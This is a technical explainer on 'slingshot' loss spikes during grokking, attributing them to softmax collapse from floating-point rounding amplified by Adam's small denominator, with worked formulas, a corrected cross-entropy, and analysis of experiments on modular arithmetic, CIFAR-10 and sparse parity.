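Thilak and colleagues found the same association on other arithmetic tasks, with various fractions of the data used for training. Liu and colleagues also saw slingshots disappear at 10⁻⁵, and they saw fewer at 10⁻⁶.

The sweep can't isolate the effect of the spikes, because a larger ε also shrinks the optimizer's steps. As the table shows, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ makes the step about 92 times smaller at this gradient. The full run of 500,000 steps at the larger value would then move the weight only as far as about 5,400 steps at the smaller one, and in the default run, validation accuracy didn't begin to rise until after 100,000 steps. The network with ε = 10⁻⁵ may not have trained long enough. The true difference is probably smaller than 92-fold, because a network that takes smaller steps fits its data less closely and so keeps larger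 gradients. Even so, anything that late training does for generalization would be slower at a larger ε, with or without spikes.

The same problem affects the cosine distances. On addition, multiplication and division, the feature-producing layers stayed close to their initial direction when ε was 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴, but smaller steps alone could explain this. With weight decay, ε also changes where training ends up, and Barron and colleagues found that it determines how confident the network eventually becomes.

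On the synthetic data, however, the run with the highest validation accuracy used ε = 10⁻⁵ and still had slingshots. So a small ε doesn't always improve generalization, and 10⁻⁵ isn't always large enough to prevent the instability.

### How closely grokking follows slingshots

Every run on 18 further datasets, which covered seven arithmetic operations with different training fractions, showed both slingshots and generalization. Because there were no runs without slingshots for comparison, this adds little evidence that one causes the other. In the wider ε sweep, some runs had slingshots but did not grok, so slingshots were not sufficient for grokking.

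Thilak and colleagues trained the transformer on division using SGD with momentum at three learning rates, for 1.5 million steps, three times as long as with Adam. They saw neither slingshots nor generalization. This result is hard to interpret because the failure to generalize may be unrelated to the absence of slingshots. Without weight decay, SGD's steps shrink along with the gradient once the network has fitted its training data. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate by Lyu and colleagues that grokking with cross-entropy and no weight decay would take gradient descent around 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

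The association was looser for natural images. Thilak and colleagues trained a vision transformer on between 10,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at three learning rates and recorded when each run reached its best test accuracy. This was usually after the first slingshot, but in some runs it was before. Comparing the best checkpoints also favors the longer part of the run, because it has more chances to produce a high score.

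Thilak and colleagues also found that networks could generalize without clear slingshots. With weight decay, the network reached high validation accuracy much sooner. They describe this training as stable in the main text, but report instabilities in the loss and accuracy in the appendix. In another experiment, they rescaled the last layer's weights and inputs to length 1 and divided the resulting logits by a constant. When the constant was 0.25, the network learned division without any visible instability, and its validation accuracy still rose late in training. So in their experiments, grokking required slingshots only when nothing else limited the norms.

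They suggested that preventing uncontrolled norm growth may matter most for generalization. A later experiment makes that doubtful as a general rule. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) got networks to grok without regularization by changing the loss, even though the weight norm grew substantially.

Barron and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for transformers like this one, which apply LayerNorm before the output layer and have no weight decay. Each spike increases the norm of the weights before the LayerNorm, which acts like lowering the learning rate. If that is why slingshots help, a planned cut in the learning rate should improve validation accuracy as much as the spike does.

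## Rounding errors in the loss as the cause of slingshots

Liu and colleagues attributed slingshots to rounding errors because computing the loss in 64-bit arithmetic eliminates the slingshots, even if the rest of the network stays in 32-bit. The errors occur only on examples that the network already classifies with high confidence, and each error is smaller than one ten-millionth. They can cause a spike only if they accumulate over many steps and the optimizer then amplifies the result.

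### How a gradient becomes exactly zero

Computers store most numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. The 32-bit format, fp32, keeps 24 of these digits, the shorter bf16 keeps 8, and the longer fp64 keeps 53. The numbers a format can represent lie closer together near zero than near 1. In fp32, the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012, while the smallest positive numbers are around 10⁻³⁸. So fp32 can represent 0.00000003, but adding it to 1 gives exactly 1. Prieto and colleagues call this an absorption error.

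The standard softmax code performs just such an addition. To prevent overflow, it first subtracts the largest logit from all the others. In a confident and correct prediction, the largest logit belongs to the correct class t, whose exponential then becomes e⁰ = 1. The exponentials of the wrong classes add up to e to the power of minus the logit margin:

```
margin = z_t − log Σ_{j≠t} exp(z_j)
q_t    = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin))
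loss   = log(1 + exp(−margin))
```

Here q_t is the probability the network gives the correct class. Once exp(−margin) is less than half the gap between 1 and the next larger floating-point number, the sum rounds to 1. The loss becomes log 1 = 0, and the gradient on the correct logit, q_t − 1, becomes exactly zero. The gradients on the wrong logits stay nonzero because each equals the probability of its class, and floating point can represent very small probabilities accurately. Prieto and colleagues named this softmax collapse.

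Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derived the margin at which it begins. With b significant digits, half the gap above 1 is 2⁻ᵇ, so the limit is b times the natural logarithm of 2:

| Format | Significant digits | Margin limit | Total probability of the wrong classes at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 5.5 | 0.0039 |
| fp32 | 24 | 16.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
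| fp64 | 53 | 36.7 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In bf16, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 99.7% is already past the limit. These values match those Barron and colleagues found in their experiments. Prieto and colleagues and Liu and colleagues put the fp32 limit at about 16, because they use a slightly different rounding threshold and compare the correct logit only with the largest wrong one.

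Barron and colleagues give the example of a network with three classes and logits of 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct. The margin is 18 minus the logarithm of 2, or 17.3, which is past the fp32 limit:

| Quantity | Exact value | Standard fp32 code |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient on the correct logit | −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient on each wrong logit | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |
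| Sum of the three gradients | 0 | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ |

Training still lowers both wrong logits but no longer raises the correct one. Prieto and colleagues showed that collapse can stop a network from generalizing, but left open whether it also causes slingshots. They suggested that the zero gradients might shrink Adam's second-moment estimate v until a large update moved the network out of collapse.

### How the last layer drifts

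Liu and colleagues focused on the sum of the logit gradients over the classes, which is zero in exact arithmetic. The last layer has one row of weights, Wₖ, for each class k, and the logit of that class is the product of Wₖ and the layer's input, the feature vector h. The gradient on each row is therefore the gradient on that class's logit times h. In exact arithmetic, these row gradients also sum to zero, so gradient descent never changes the average row, W̄.

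After softmax collapse they no longer cancel. Let δ be the total probability of the wrong classes, K the number of classes and μ the average feature vector. The logit gradients for a collapsed example now add up to δ, so each step moves the average row slightly in the direction opposite to μ. The error also affects the features. The gradient on h is the sum of the rows, each multiplied by its logit gradient, and it now contains the term δ·W̄. Descent therefore pushes the features away from W̄. Together, the two effects give

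```
W̄ₜ₊₁ = W̄ₜ − (ηδ/K)·μₜ
μₜ₊₁ = μₜ − ηδ·W̄ₜ
```

Suppose W̄ starts at zero. The first equation makes it point away from μ. In the second, moving away from W̄ then means moving further along μ, so the average feature grows. A larger μ in turn pushes W̄ further away. If W̄ equals −μ/√K, both vectors grow by the same factor per step:

```
1 + ηδ/√K
```

Any other starting point with a component in this direction ends up close to it, because the only other pattern of motion shrinks. The average row and the average feature then grow exponentially in opposite directions, which Liu and colleagues call numerical feature inflation.

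In the experiments, the average feature grew slowly until most training examples had collapsed, then grew quickly. The cosine similarity between W̄ and μ approached −1, as the equations predict.

Adam can make the vectors grow much faster than gradient descent does. With 10 classes and δ = 3 × 10⁻⁸, gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001 would take about 70 billion steps to double them. When Adam's √v is far below its constant ε of 10⁻⁸, dividing by ε raises the effective learning rate to 100,000, and the vectors would double in about 730 steps. These figures are only a rough guide, because the equations treat the features as if training could move them directly, but they help explain why Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots with Adam and not with SGD. In fp32, an ordinary gradient step can also be too small to change a weight. A weight of 0.1 stays the same if the update is below about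 4 × 10⁻⁹, and a gradient of 10⁻⁷ at a learning rate of 0.001 gives an update of only 10⁻¹⁰. Prieto and colleagues observed that such lost updates became much more common as the gradients shrank in a network trained with SGD.

The derivation also assumes that all examples of a class have the same features, that the class averages are arranged symmetrically around the overall average, and that each row lines up with its class. It further assumes that the classes are equally common and that δ stays nearly constant.

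The growth of W̄ does not change the network's predicted probabilities, because W̄ adds the same number, W̄·h, to every logit for a given input, and softmax is unaffected by such a shift. Under the assumptions of the derivation, the growth of the features along μ also shifts all logits equally. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, even the correct classes' logits became strongly negative before a spike. The weight norm, the feature norm and the average logit can therefore all change rapidly before a slingshot while the network's predictions hardly change.

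### From drift to spike

In a real network, the examples of a class don't all have the same features. Those closer to the decision boundary have a larger δ, so inflation moves them faster. Liu and colleagues argue that the spread within a class eventually becomes as large as the distance between classes, which reduces the margins of some outlying examples. When the margin of one of these examples falls below the limit, the gradient on the example's correct logit suddenly returns.

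Adam's v is very small by then, which leads to the update of 0.4η that Liu and colleagues calculated. In their calculation, the gradient on a single weight rises from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, about the smallest returning gradient that fp32 rounding allows by their definition of the limit. With β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95 and no start-up corrections, Adam's formulas give

```
m    = 0.9 × 3×10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 1.19×10⁻⁷                      = 1.46×10⁻⁸
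√v   = √(0.95 × (3×10⁻⁹)² + 0.05 × (1.19×10⁻⁷)²)           = 2.7×10⁻⁸
step = 0.001 × 1.46×10⁻⁸ / (2.7×10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸)               = 4×10⁻⁴
```

The 10⁻⁸ in the last line is ε, which Adam adds outside the square root. Liu and colleagues print it inside the root, which would give a step of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. But their result of 4 × 10⁻⁴ agrees with the standard formula and with the size of the updates they measured at a spike.

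This agreement is little evidence of where the returning gradient came from. If the gradient is much larger than both ε and its earlier values, the step is close to Kingma and Ba's figure for a weight with no earlier gradients, which is 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ for these settings. A returning gradient a hundred times larger would give almost the same step. Liu and colleagues also tried β₂ = 0.999 and β₂ = 0.9 and found spikes consistent with the same calculation, which gives 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.1 × 10⁻⁴. These results confirm how Adam responds to a returning gradient, but they don't show why the gradient disappeared.

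The calculation also doesn't explain why the updates were so small before the spike. A steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ would produce steps of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, but the average update was around 10⁻⁵. A typical weight must have had a much smaller gradient, around 10⁻¹⁰, or one that kept changing sign. If the earlier gradient was 10⁻¹⁰, the step at the spike would still be 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, so the estimate for the spike holds.

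Margins may also fall below the limit without feature inflation. Barron and colleagues, who also observed slingshots with weight decay, attribute the fall to weight decay or to the remaining gradients on the wrong logits. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and therefore the logits, while almost no gradient opposes it. In both accounts, softmax collapse comes first, and the spike occurs when the missing gradient returns.

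Thilak and colleagues had also asked why the weight norm stops growing after a spike. The spike lowers the margins, so the logit gradients add up to zero again and the drift stops until the network is confident again. Liu and colleagues found that the shape of the norm curve also depends on the architecture. In a fully connected network without normalization, the last layer's norm grew continuously. Applying LayerNorm just before the last layer produced the alternating growth and plateaus that Thilak and colleagues had described.

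### Which changes prevent the spikes

Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer and a fully connected network on division modulo 97, and several image classifiers on CIFAR-10, all without weight decay. Various changes to these networks and their training tested different parts of the explanation:

| Change | Effect on slingshots |
|---|---|
| fp64 for the whole network | Eliminated |
| fp64 only for the logits and loss | Eliminated |
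| Subtracting the average logit gradient from each logit gradient | Eliminated |
| Batch normalization just before the last layer | Eliminated |
| Batch normalization only within the convolutional layers | Still present |
| LayerNorm just before the last layer | Earlier |
| Limiting the differences between logits to 100 | Still present |

The most informative test of what causes these spikes is to change only the precision of the loss, keeping the architecture the same and the weights and optimizer in fp32. This test shows that rounding in the loss is necessary for the spikes. The limit on logit differences rules out underflow, a separate rounding problem in which a number is too close to zero for the format to represent. In fp32, the smallest softmax probabilities underflow once the logits differ by more than about 103.

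Subtracting the average logit gradient, which Liu and colleagues call zero-sum projection, makes the gradients sum to zero but doesn't correct the rounding error. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, the standard gradients are 0, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.52 × 10⁻⁸. After the subtraction, they become −1.02 × 10⁻⁸, 0.51 × 10⁻⁸ and 0.51 × 10⁻⁸, each a third of its true value. With K classes and equal wrong logits, the fraction is 1/K. The correct logit's gradient therefore still drops suddenly at the limit, but no longer to zero, and the average row stops drifting. The spikes also disappear, which supports the claim that the drift is necessary for them. However, the test doesn't fully isolate the drift, because the restored part of the gradient also keeps v from decaying as far.

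The normalization results support the role of the average feature, μ. Batch normalization just before the last layer subtracts the average over the batch, which removes μ. If it is used only in earlier layers, the ReLU units that follow can produce a nonzero average again. LayerNorm rescales each example separately, so the examples can still drift in a common direction.

All of Liu and colleagues' image classifiers spiked except ResNet-18, which they attribute to how quickly its δ fell. Growth is exponential only if δ stays roughly constant. If δ falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step, the total growth is only a power of t. In the architectures that spiked, δ fell slowly or leveled off before the spike, while in ResNet-18 it kept falling rapidly. This fits the theory, but ResNet-18 differs from the other networks in many ways, and Liu and colleagues did not report testing whether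 it would spike if its δ fell more slowly.

The spikes also don't depend on having little data. With full-dataset training, they occurred on CIFAR-10 subsets of 200, 2,000 and 20,000 images and on all 50,000. Random batches make them harder to see, since some examples usually stay below the limit and keep Adam's averages from decaying. In VGG11, one of the convolutional networks that spiked in full-dataset training, about half the examples had collapsed after a million steps with batches of 256 images, but there was no visible spike in the loss. Feature inflation still made the average feature and the logits grow rapidly late in training, and subtracting W̄ or adding batch normalization before the last layer slowed this growth considerably.

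### Calculating the loss without the rounding error

A more direct remedy is to avoid adding the small number to 1. The gradient on the correct logit has two equivalent formulas:

```
1/(1 + exp(−margin)) − 1   =   −exp(−margin) / (1 + exp(−margin))
```

Standard code uses the left side, which rounds to zero when the denominator rounds to 1. On the right side, the denominator still rounds to 1, but this hardly matters because the numerator keeps the small number. Barron and colleagues built their corrected cross-entropy on this form:

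```
s    = Σ_{j≠t} exp(z_j − z_t)
loss = log1p(s)
g_j  = exp(z_j − z_t) / (1 + s)     for each wrong class j
g_t  = −Σ_{j≠t} g_j
```

Here g is the gradient on each logit, and log1p is a standard library function that calculates log(1 + s) accurately for small s. Their code also subtracts the largest logit where necessary to prevent overflow. In fp32, for logits of 9, −9 and −9, this method gives a loss of 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ and gradients that sum to zero. The slingshots disappeared, so a network can avoid them without higher precision.

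Maaz tested the functions with automatically generated inputs, checking whether certain derivatives of softmax add up to zero as they should. PyTorch's standard softmax failed even in fp64 for the logits 0 and 37, whose margin is just past the limit of 36.7. The first code Barron and colleagues published produced invalid gradients (NaN, "not a number") on some extreme inputs. The same failure would occur in a language model's attention layers, which mask later positions by setting their logits to minus infinity. Using log1p, as above, solves the problem. Barron and colleagues acknowledged the error and said the internal code behind their experiments did not have it.

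### Why the choice of epsilon matters

Correcting the loss does not stop margins from growing. With weight decay, Barron and colleagues found that the margin levels off at a value determined by Adam's ε. When the weights stop changing, AdamW's gradient step must exactly balance the decay. Both running averages have then settled at the current gradient g, so each weight θ satisfies

```
g/(|g| + ε) + λθ = 0
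```

where λ is the decay coefficient. As the network becomes more confident, g shrinks in proportion to exp(−margin). While |g| is well above ε, the first term stays close to 1 or −1 and the margin keeps growing. Once |g| is well below ε, the term shrinks in proportion to g/ε, and weight decay balances it. Ignoring constant factors, this happens when exp(−margin) is about ε, so

```
equilibrium margin ≈ log(1/ε)
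```

For the default ε of 10⁻⁸, the equilibrium margin is 18.4, above the fp32 limit of 16.6. The margin reaches the limit before it settles, which causes slingshots. For ε = 10⁻⁷, the equilibrium is 16.1, so the margin settles just below the limit and there are no slingshots. In general, the equilibrium is below the limit if ε is larger than 2⁻ᵇ, which is 6 × 10⁻⁸ in fp32 and 0.0039 in bf16.

Barron and colleagues checked the formula with a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1. The final margins were:

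| | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted equilibrium | 18.4 | 27.6 | 36.8 |
| Corrected loss in bf16, fp32 or fp64 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 36.8 |
| Standard loss in bf16 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Standard loss in fp32 | 13.0 | 15.1 | 12.7 |
| Standard loss in fp64 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 30.1 |
| Zero-sum projection in fp32 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 18.9 |

With the corrected loss, the margins agree closely with the prediction in every format. With the standard loss, they agree only when the equilibrium margin is below the format's limit. At ε = 10⁻¹⁶ the equilibrium is just above the limit for fp64, and the standard loss fails there too, so higher precision only moves the problem to a larger margin. Zero-sum projection prevents the spikes but leaves the correct logit's gradient too small, and the margin stalls near 19 when ε is very small.

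The formula ignores constant factors, and an equilibrium of 16.1 is only 0.5 below the limit of 16.6. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the measured margin was also 0.5 below the prediction, so another network or a different weight decay could shift the boundary between spiking and not spiking.

Without weight decay, nothing balances the gradient step, so the margins grow past log(1/ε) and a larger ε only delays the collapse. Once the gradient is well below ε, the step shrinks in proportion to the gradient, and each unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as long as the last. For ε = 10⁻⁵, the slowdown begins at a margin of about 11.5, and by the fp32 limit the margin would be growing roughly 170 times more slowly. Thilak and colleagues had no weight decay to hold the margin below that limit, yet they saw no slingshots in 500,000 steps at ε = 10⁻⁵, and fewer at 10⁻⁷ than at 10⁻⁸. The slowdown could explain both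 results.

### Is a slingshot a loss of stability?

Liu and colleagues distinguish slingshots from the edge of stability, where a step is too long for the curvature. They trained a narrow network with hidden layers of 20 units, and in fp32 its loss spiked both early and late in training. In fp64, the late spikes disappeared but the early oscillations remained, so only the late instability depended on rounding error. The early instability occurred while the sharpness was still high.

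They also argue that curvature can't cause the late spikes because it vanishes. With cross-entropy, the curvature with respect to the logits depends on the probabilities q:

```
H_z = diag(q) − q·qᵀ
```

The eigenvalues of this matrix add up to 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, their total is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and it falls to zero as the network becomes certain. Liu and colleagues proved that the sharpness of the whole network also goes to zero if the derivatives of its outputs with respect to the weights stay bounded. Feature inflation makes this condition harder to meet, because the derivatives with respect to the last layer's weights are the features themselves, which grow exponentially.

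The more serious problem is that the proof concerns the ordinary Hessian, while Adam's stability depends on the preconditioned one. Liu and colleagues state this stability condition, but their theorem doesn't cover it. At β₁ = 0.9 and a learning rate η of 0.001, Adam becomes unstable when the preconditioned sharpness reaches 38/η, or 38,000. When √v is far below ε = 10⁻⁸, Adam multiplies the curvature by 10⁸, so an ordinary sharpness of 0.00038 is enough to make it unstable.

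By a rough estimate, a slingshot could reach this value. The curvature of one example's loss with respect to the correct class's row, measured along the feature vector, is q(1 − q) times that vector's squared length. At the fp32 limit, q(1 − q) is 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the feature lengths of around 100 that Liu and colleagues report would give a curvature of 0.0006. Averaging over examples from different classes would lower this several-fold, and v may not have decayed all the way below ε. Other layers would add curvature. The estimate is too rough to determine whether Adam becomes unstable, but a vanishing Hessian isn't enough to rule it out.

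In exact arithmetic, cross-entropy is partly protected from the spikes that Adam produces on a parabola. A parabola's curvature stays constant as v falls, but in a confident classifier the gradient and the curvature both shrink in proportion to exp(−margin). If v keeps up with the gradient and the features don't grow, the ratio of curvature to √v stays roughly constant. Softmax collapse raises this ratio by removing part of the gradient while the true loss keeps its curvature. The smooth training with the corrected loss fits this explanation.

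Liu and colleagues also tested label smoothing, which sets the correct class's target slightly below 1 and spreads the rest over the other classes. It eliminated the rounding spikes but introduced new ones that did not depend on precision. With smoothing, the loss reaches its minimum at finite logits, where the curvature is positive. For 10 classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the eigenvalues of H_z add up to 0.19 at the minimum. The gradient still falls to zero there, as it does on a parabola. Liu and colleagues attribute the new spikes to the edge of stability, but Adam's decaying v could also contribute, as in the experiments of Bai and colleagues.

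Liu and colleagues also separated the effect of Adam's large steps from that of its running averages. Once the training loss had reached exactly zero, they switched from Adam to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000, close to Adam's largest effective rate. A spike occurred at about the same epoch as with Adam, but the network never recovered. The running averages are therefore not needed at the moment of the spike if the steps are already that large. Stability can explain the failure to recover, because gradient descent at this learning rate is stable only when the sharpness is below 0.00002. Adam recovers because the spike raises v, which shortens its steps.

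Smaller learning rates made slingshots more likely in Liu and colleagues' sweep from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵. This counts against a simple stability explanation, because a smaller learning rate raises the stability limit of 38/η. They suggest that larger steps keep the network out of sharp minima. The sweep doesn't test this suggestion, which relies on curvature even though they otherwise reject curvature as the cause of slingshots.

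Adam can also amplify a rounding error without becoming unstable first. Barron and colleagues trained a student network to match a teacher's probabilities, starting from an exact copy of the teacher. The true gradient was zero, so the student should not have moved. In bf16, standard code left a gradient of about 10⁻³, and Adam drove the student away from the teacher. In fp32, the leftover gradient was about 10⁻⁸, but this is roughly equal to Adam's ε, so Adam's first step for such a gradient is about half the learning rate. The student briefly moved away from the teacher and then nearly returned. In fp64, a leftover gradient of 10⁻¹⁷ produced steps too small to change the fp32 weights. The student stayed in place in all three formats when the loss function directly calculated the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

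The spike in a slingshot could begin with a similar single oversized step, when the missing gradient returns while v is very small. Or Adam could already be unstable by then, so that even a slight disturbance would grow. In either case, rounding triggers the spike and Adam's small denominator amplifies it. Measuring the preconditioned curvature along the gradient in the steps just before the gradient returns would distinguish the two possibilities. For the narrow network, Liu and colleagues plotted only the largest eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian.

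## Slingshots in networks that learn sparse parity

In 2024, Wilson Wu produced slingshots with the hinge loss, which contains no softmax or exponentials, so rounding errors in the softmax (softmax collapse) can't explain them. Weight decay starts the instability in these runs. In separate runs with cross-entropy, Wu compared a slingshot's effect on test loss with that of a random jump of the same size.

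### The task and the network

In Wu's version of the task, each input has 40 bits, written as 1 or −1. The label is the product of three of them, and the network must learn from examples which of the 9,880 possible triples it is. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, explain why the search is hard. Suppose the relevant bits are x₁, x₂ and x₃, and a learner guesses that the label is x₁x₂. The guess is right whenever x₃ is 1, which is half the time, so it does no better than a guess based on three irrelevant bits.

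Wu trained a network with about 5,400 weights and one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units. Wu used the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.01 and otherwise default settings, including β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999.

### How weight decay causes a slingshot

For a label y of 1 or −1 and a network output f, the hinge loss is

```
loss = max(0, 1 − y·f)
```

If the label is 1 and the output is 1.2, the loss is zero and stays zero under small changes to the weights, so the gradient is zero even in exact arithmetic. Once the network fits every training example this well, the whole gradient is zero. Adam's average gradient m then falls to 1% of its value within 44 steps, while its second-moment estimate v takes about 4,600 steps.

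AdamW applies weight decay separately from these averages, so the weights keep shrinking. If the weights and biases of both layers shrink by 10%, the output shrinks by about 19%, from 1.2 to 0.97. The example's loss is now only 0.03, but its gradient returns at full strength because the hinge loss has the same slope at a loss of 0.03 as at a loss of 3.

The size of the next step depends on how far v has decayed. For a returning gradient g, and ignoring ε, Adam's formulas give:

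| v just before the gradient returns | First step | Time for v to decay this far from g² |
|---|---|---|
| g² | 0.1η | 0 steps |
| g²/100 | 0.95η | 4,600 steps |
| g²/1,000 | 2.2η | 6,900 steps |
| g²/100,000 | 3.1η | 11,500 steps |

As v approaches zero, the first step approaches Kingma and Ba's limit of √10 times the learning rate η, or about 3.2η. If the gradient returns too soon, the step is not oversized. One of Wu's hinge-loss runs had three slingshots, but the gradient also returned twice without causing one. Wu suggested that v had not yet decayed far enough.

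Slingshots can occur without the factor of √10. Wu still saw them with β₂ = 0.99, where the first step is only η, though they seemed smaller and more frequent. Later steps can be larger than the first if successive gradients point the same way, as they did on average in these runs. If the gradient were perfectly steady, the step would peak at about 2.1η after 13 updates with β₂ = 0.99, compared with 6.6η at the default β₂.

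The mechanism also explains why the weight norm jumps. Shrinking the weights raised the loss, so gradient descent would make them larger again. Adam's first step may point in a different direction, because it depends almost entirely on the sign of each weight's gradient. But Wu found that the cosine similarity between the updates and the weights reached its highest positive values during the slingshots. The updates were also larger then than at the start of training.

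### From hinge loss to cross-entropy

With cross-entropy, larger logits always lower the loss, so its gradient opposes weight decay. Wu still observed slingshots, and v still decayed exponentially before them, but Wu thought the explanation for hinge loss applied only partly to cross-entropy.

Softmax collapse could be the missing part, because it eliminates the gradient on the correct logit, much as the hinge gradient vanishes once an output is beyond 1 on the correct side. In Barron and colleagues' account, weight decay can then pull a few examples back below the margin limit while v is tiny, as in the hinge case. On modular addition, their corrected loss removed the spikes even though weight decay remained, so weight decay alone did not cause them.

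Wu's network could also have reached the fp32 limit. Barron and colleagues found an equilibrium margin above this limit with the default ε and a decay coefficient λ of 1. PyTorch's default λ is 0.01, which, for weights of the same size, makes the gradient needed to balance weight decay 100 times smaller and so raises the equilibrium margin by about 4.6. Repeating the cross-entropy runs with the loss in fp64 would show whether rounding was necessary for the slingshots, but Wu did not report doing this.

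Wu tested the role of the optimizer's memory by resetting AdamW's state just before a slingshot. A reset sets m, v and the step count to zero, which restarts Adam's bias correction. If the gradient is well above ε, the first step after the reset has size η, compared with up to 3.2η without it, and later steps stay at η if the gradient is steady.

The resets made the instability much milder, although smaller spikes in the training and test losses remained. The resets may have caused some of these spikes, because a reset suddenly increases the step to almost η if the current gradient is well below √v but above ε. Each run also needed several resets, since v soon began to decay again.

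### The disagreement over plain Adam

Wu found no slingshots with plain Adam or without weight decay, and was unable to reproduce those that Thilak and colleagues had reported under these conditions. With hinge loss, this is what the mechanism predicts. When the network fits all its training examples with zero loss, the optimizers behave as follows:

| Optimizer | Gradient entering m and v | Behavior of v | Behavior of the weights |
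|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW with weight decay | 0 | Decays toward zero | Keep shrinking |
| Adam without weight decay | 0 | Decays toward zero | Stop once m has faded |
| Adam with weight decay added to the gradient | λθ | Tends toward (λθ)² | Keep shrinking |

Without weight decay, nothing moves the weights out of the region where the loss is zero. If the decay term is part of the gradient, v includes it and can't fall to zero while the weights are shrinking. Both averages can fall to zero only if the decay term and the loss gradient cancel each other, and then the weights barely move.

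Wu extended this argument to the original report, reasoning that m and v could decay to zero under plain Adam only if the weights were nearly stationary, and that the weights would then be unlikely to return to a region with large gradients. But Adam divides by √v, so weights can move far on tiny gradients. For example, if a weight has a steady gradient of 10⁻⁹, √v has settled at the same value and ε is 10⁻⁸, each step is about 0.09η. At Wu's learning rate, the weight would move about 0.9 in 1,000 steps.

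Softmax collapse leaves small gradients of this kind on the wrong logits. Liu and colleagues showed in 2026 that these gradients can lead to slingshots with plain Adam and no weight decay. Their results support Wu's suggestion that several instabilities may look like slingshots in a loss curve, but don't explain why Wu's network had no slingshots with plain Adam. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Barron and colleagues trained networks on parity.

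Depth is one possible reason. Liu and colleagues caution that their theory of feature inflation may oversimplify shallow networks. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reported clear slingshots in two-layer transformers but none in many one-layer models. Wu's high learning rate may also have mattered, because Liu and colleagues found slingshots more often at lower rates.

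Researchers also disagree about weight decay. Liu and colleagues argue that it normally prevents slingshots, because AdamW keeps each weight below roughly 1/λ in size and this limits the logits. But for λ = 0.01 the bound is 100, which hardly restricts the weights, and Barron and colleagues saw slingshots even with λ = 1. Whether weight decay prevents or triggers a slingshot seems to depend on whether the network first reaches a state where its gradients vanish.

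### Do slingshots help more than random jumps?

To measure the effect on generalization, Wu trained 100 networks with cross-entropy and compared the test loss before and after each slingshot. The starting point was the moment when the training loss rose above 0.1 after having been below 0.01, and the end point was its return below 0.01. Wu also measured intervals of the same length without slingshots, and random jumps made just before a slingshot, each as long as the slingshot's own jump. The last column of this table assumes natural logarithms:

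| | Median log ratio of test loss, after to before | Change in test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Slingshot | −0.438 | −35% |
| Interval without a slingshot | −0.039 | −4% |
| Random jump of the same size | −0.369 | −31% |

The test loss fell more across slingshots than during ordinary intervals of training, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. The difference between slingshots and random jumps was not significant, so there is no firm evidence that the direction of a slingshot matters. This doesn't show that the two kinds of jump are equally good, and Wu described the evidence in favor of slingshots as preliminary.

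The definition of a slingshot may exaggerate the benefit of slingshots. By the starting point, the training loss had already risen at least tenfold from its low. If the test loss had also begun to rise by then, part of its later fall was recovery from the spike. Ordinary intervals contain no such recovery, so comparing slingshots with them doesn't correct for this problem. The random jumps are a fairer comparison because they began at about the same points as the slingshots. Wu did not check whether other definitions of a slingshot gave the same result.

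In a space of 5,400 dimensions, a random jump is almost perpendicular to the slingshot, with typically only about 1% of its length lying along the slingshot's direction. If random jumps help nearly as much as the slingshot, most of the benefit must come from something other than the particular direction Adam took. Liu and colleagues propose a similar explanation for grokking, in which spikes act as perturbations that let training resume elsewhere.

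A random jump is also unlikely to find the three relevant bits. Barak and colleagues trained networks on parity a million times and saw no unusually early successes, although a random search should sometimes succeed almost immediately. They found that gradient descent steadily strengthens the relevant weights while the loss hardly changes. In Wu's runs, the network may therefore have partly learned the solution before the jump, or learned it during the training that followed. It may also just have become less confident in its wrong answers.

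The random-jump control can't separate the effect of the jump from the effect of the optimizer's response to it. A random jump can stop the network from fitting some training examples well, so their gradients return while v is still tiny. AdamW may then take the same oversized steps as in a slingshot. Wu considered a different problem, that a random jump might have a weaker effect because it doesn't update Adam's averages as a slingshot does. Resetting the optimizer immediately after a random jump would help test both possibilities, because it would prevent the oversized steps without undoing the jump.

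### What a fall in the local learning coefficient shows

Wu also found that the local learning coefficient (LLC) tended to fall after a slingshot. The LLC measures the complexity of a model near its current weights, based on how many nearby settings of the weights give almost the same loss. Let V(e) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within e of the local minimum. For small e, apart from logarithmic factors,

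```
V(e) ∝ e^LLC
```

Halving e then shrinks the volume about 1,000-fold if the LLC is 10, but only 32-fold if it is 5. A lower LLC means the network's weights can vary in more ways without worsening the fit to the data, so the network is effectively simpler. In a region where the hinge loss is zero everywhere, the volume doesn't shrink at all and the LLC is zero, so Wu estimated the LLC only for cross-entropy.

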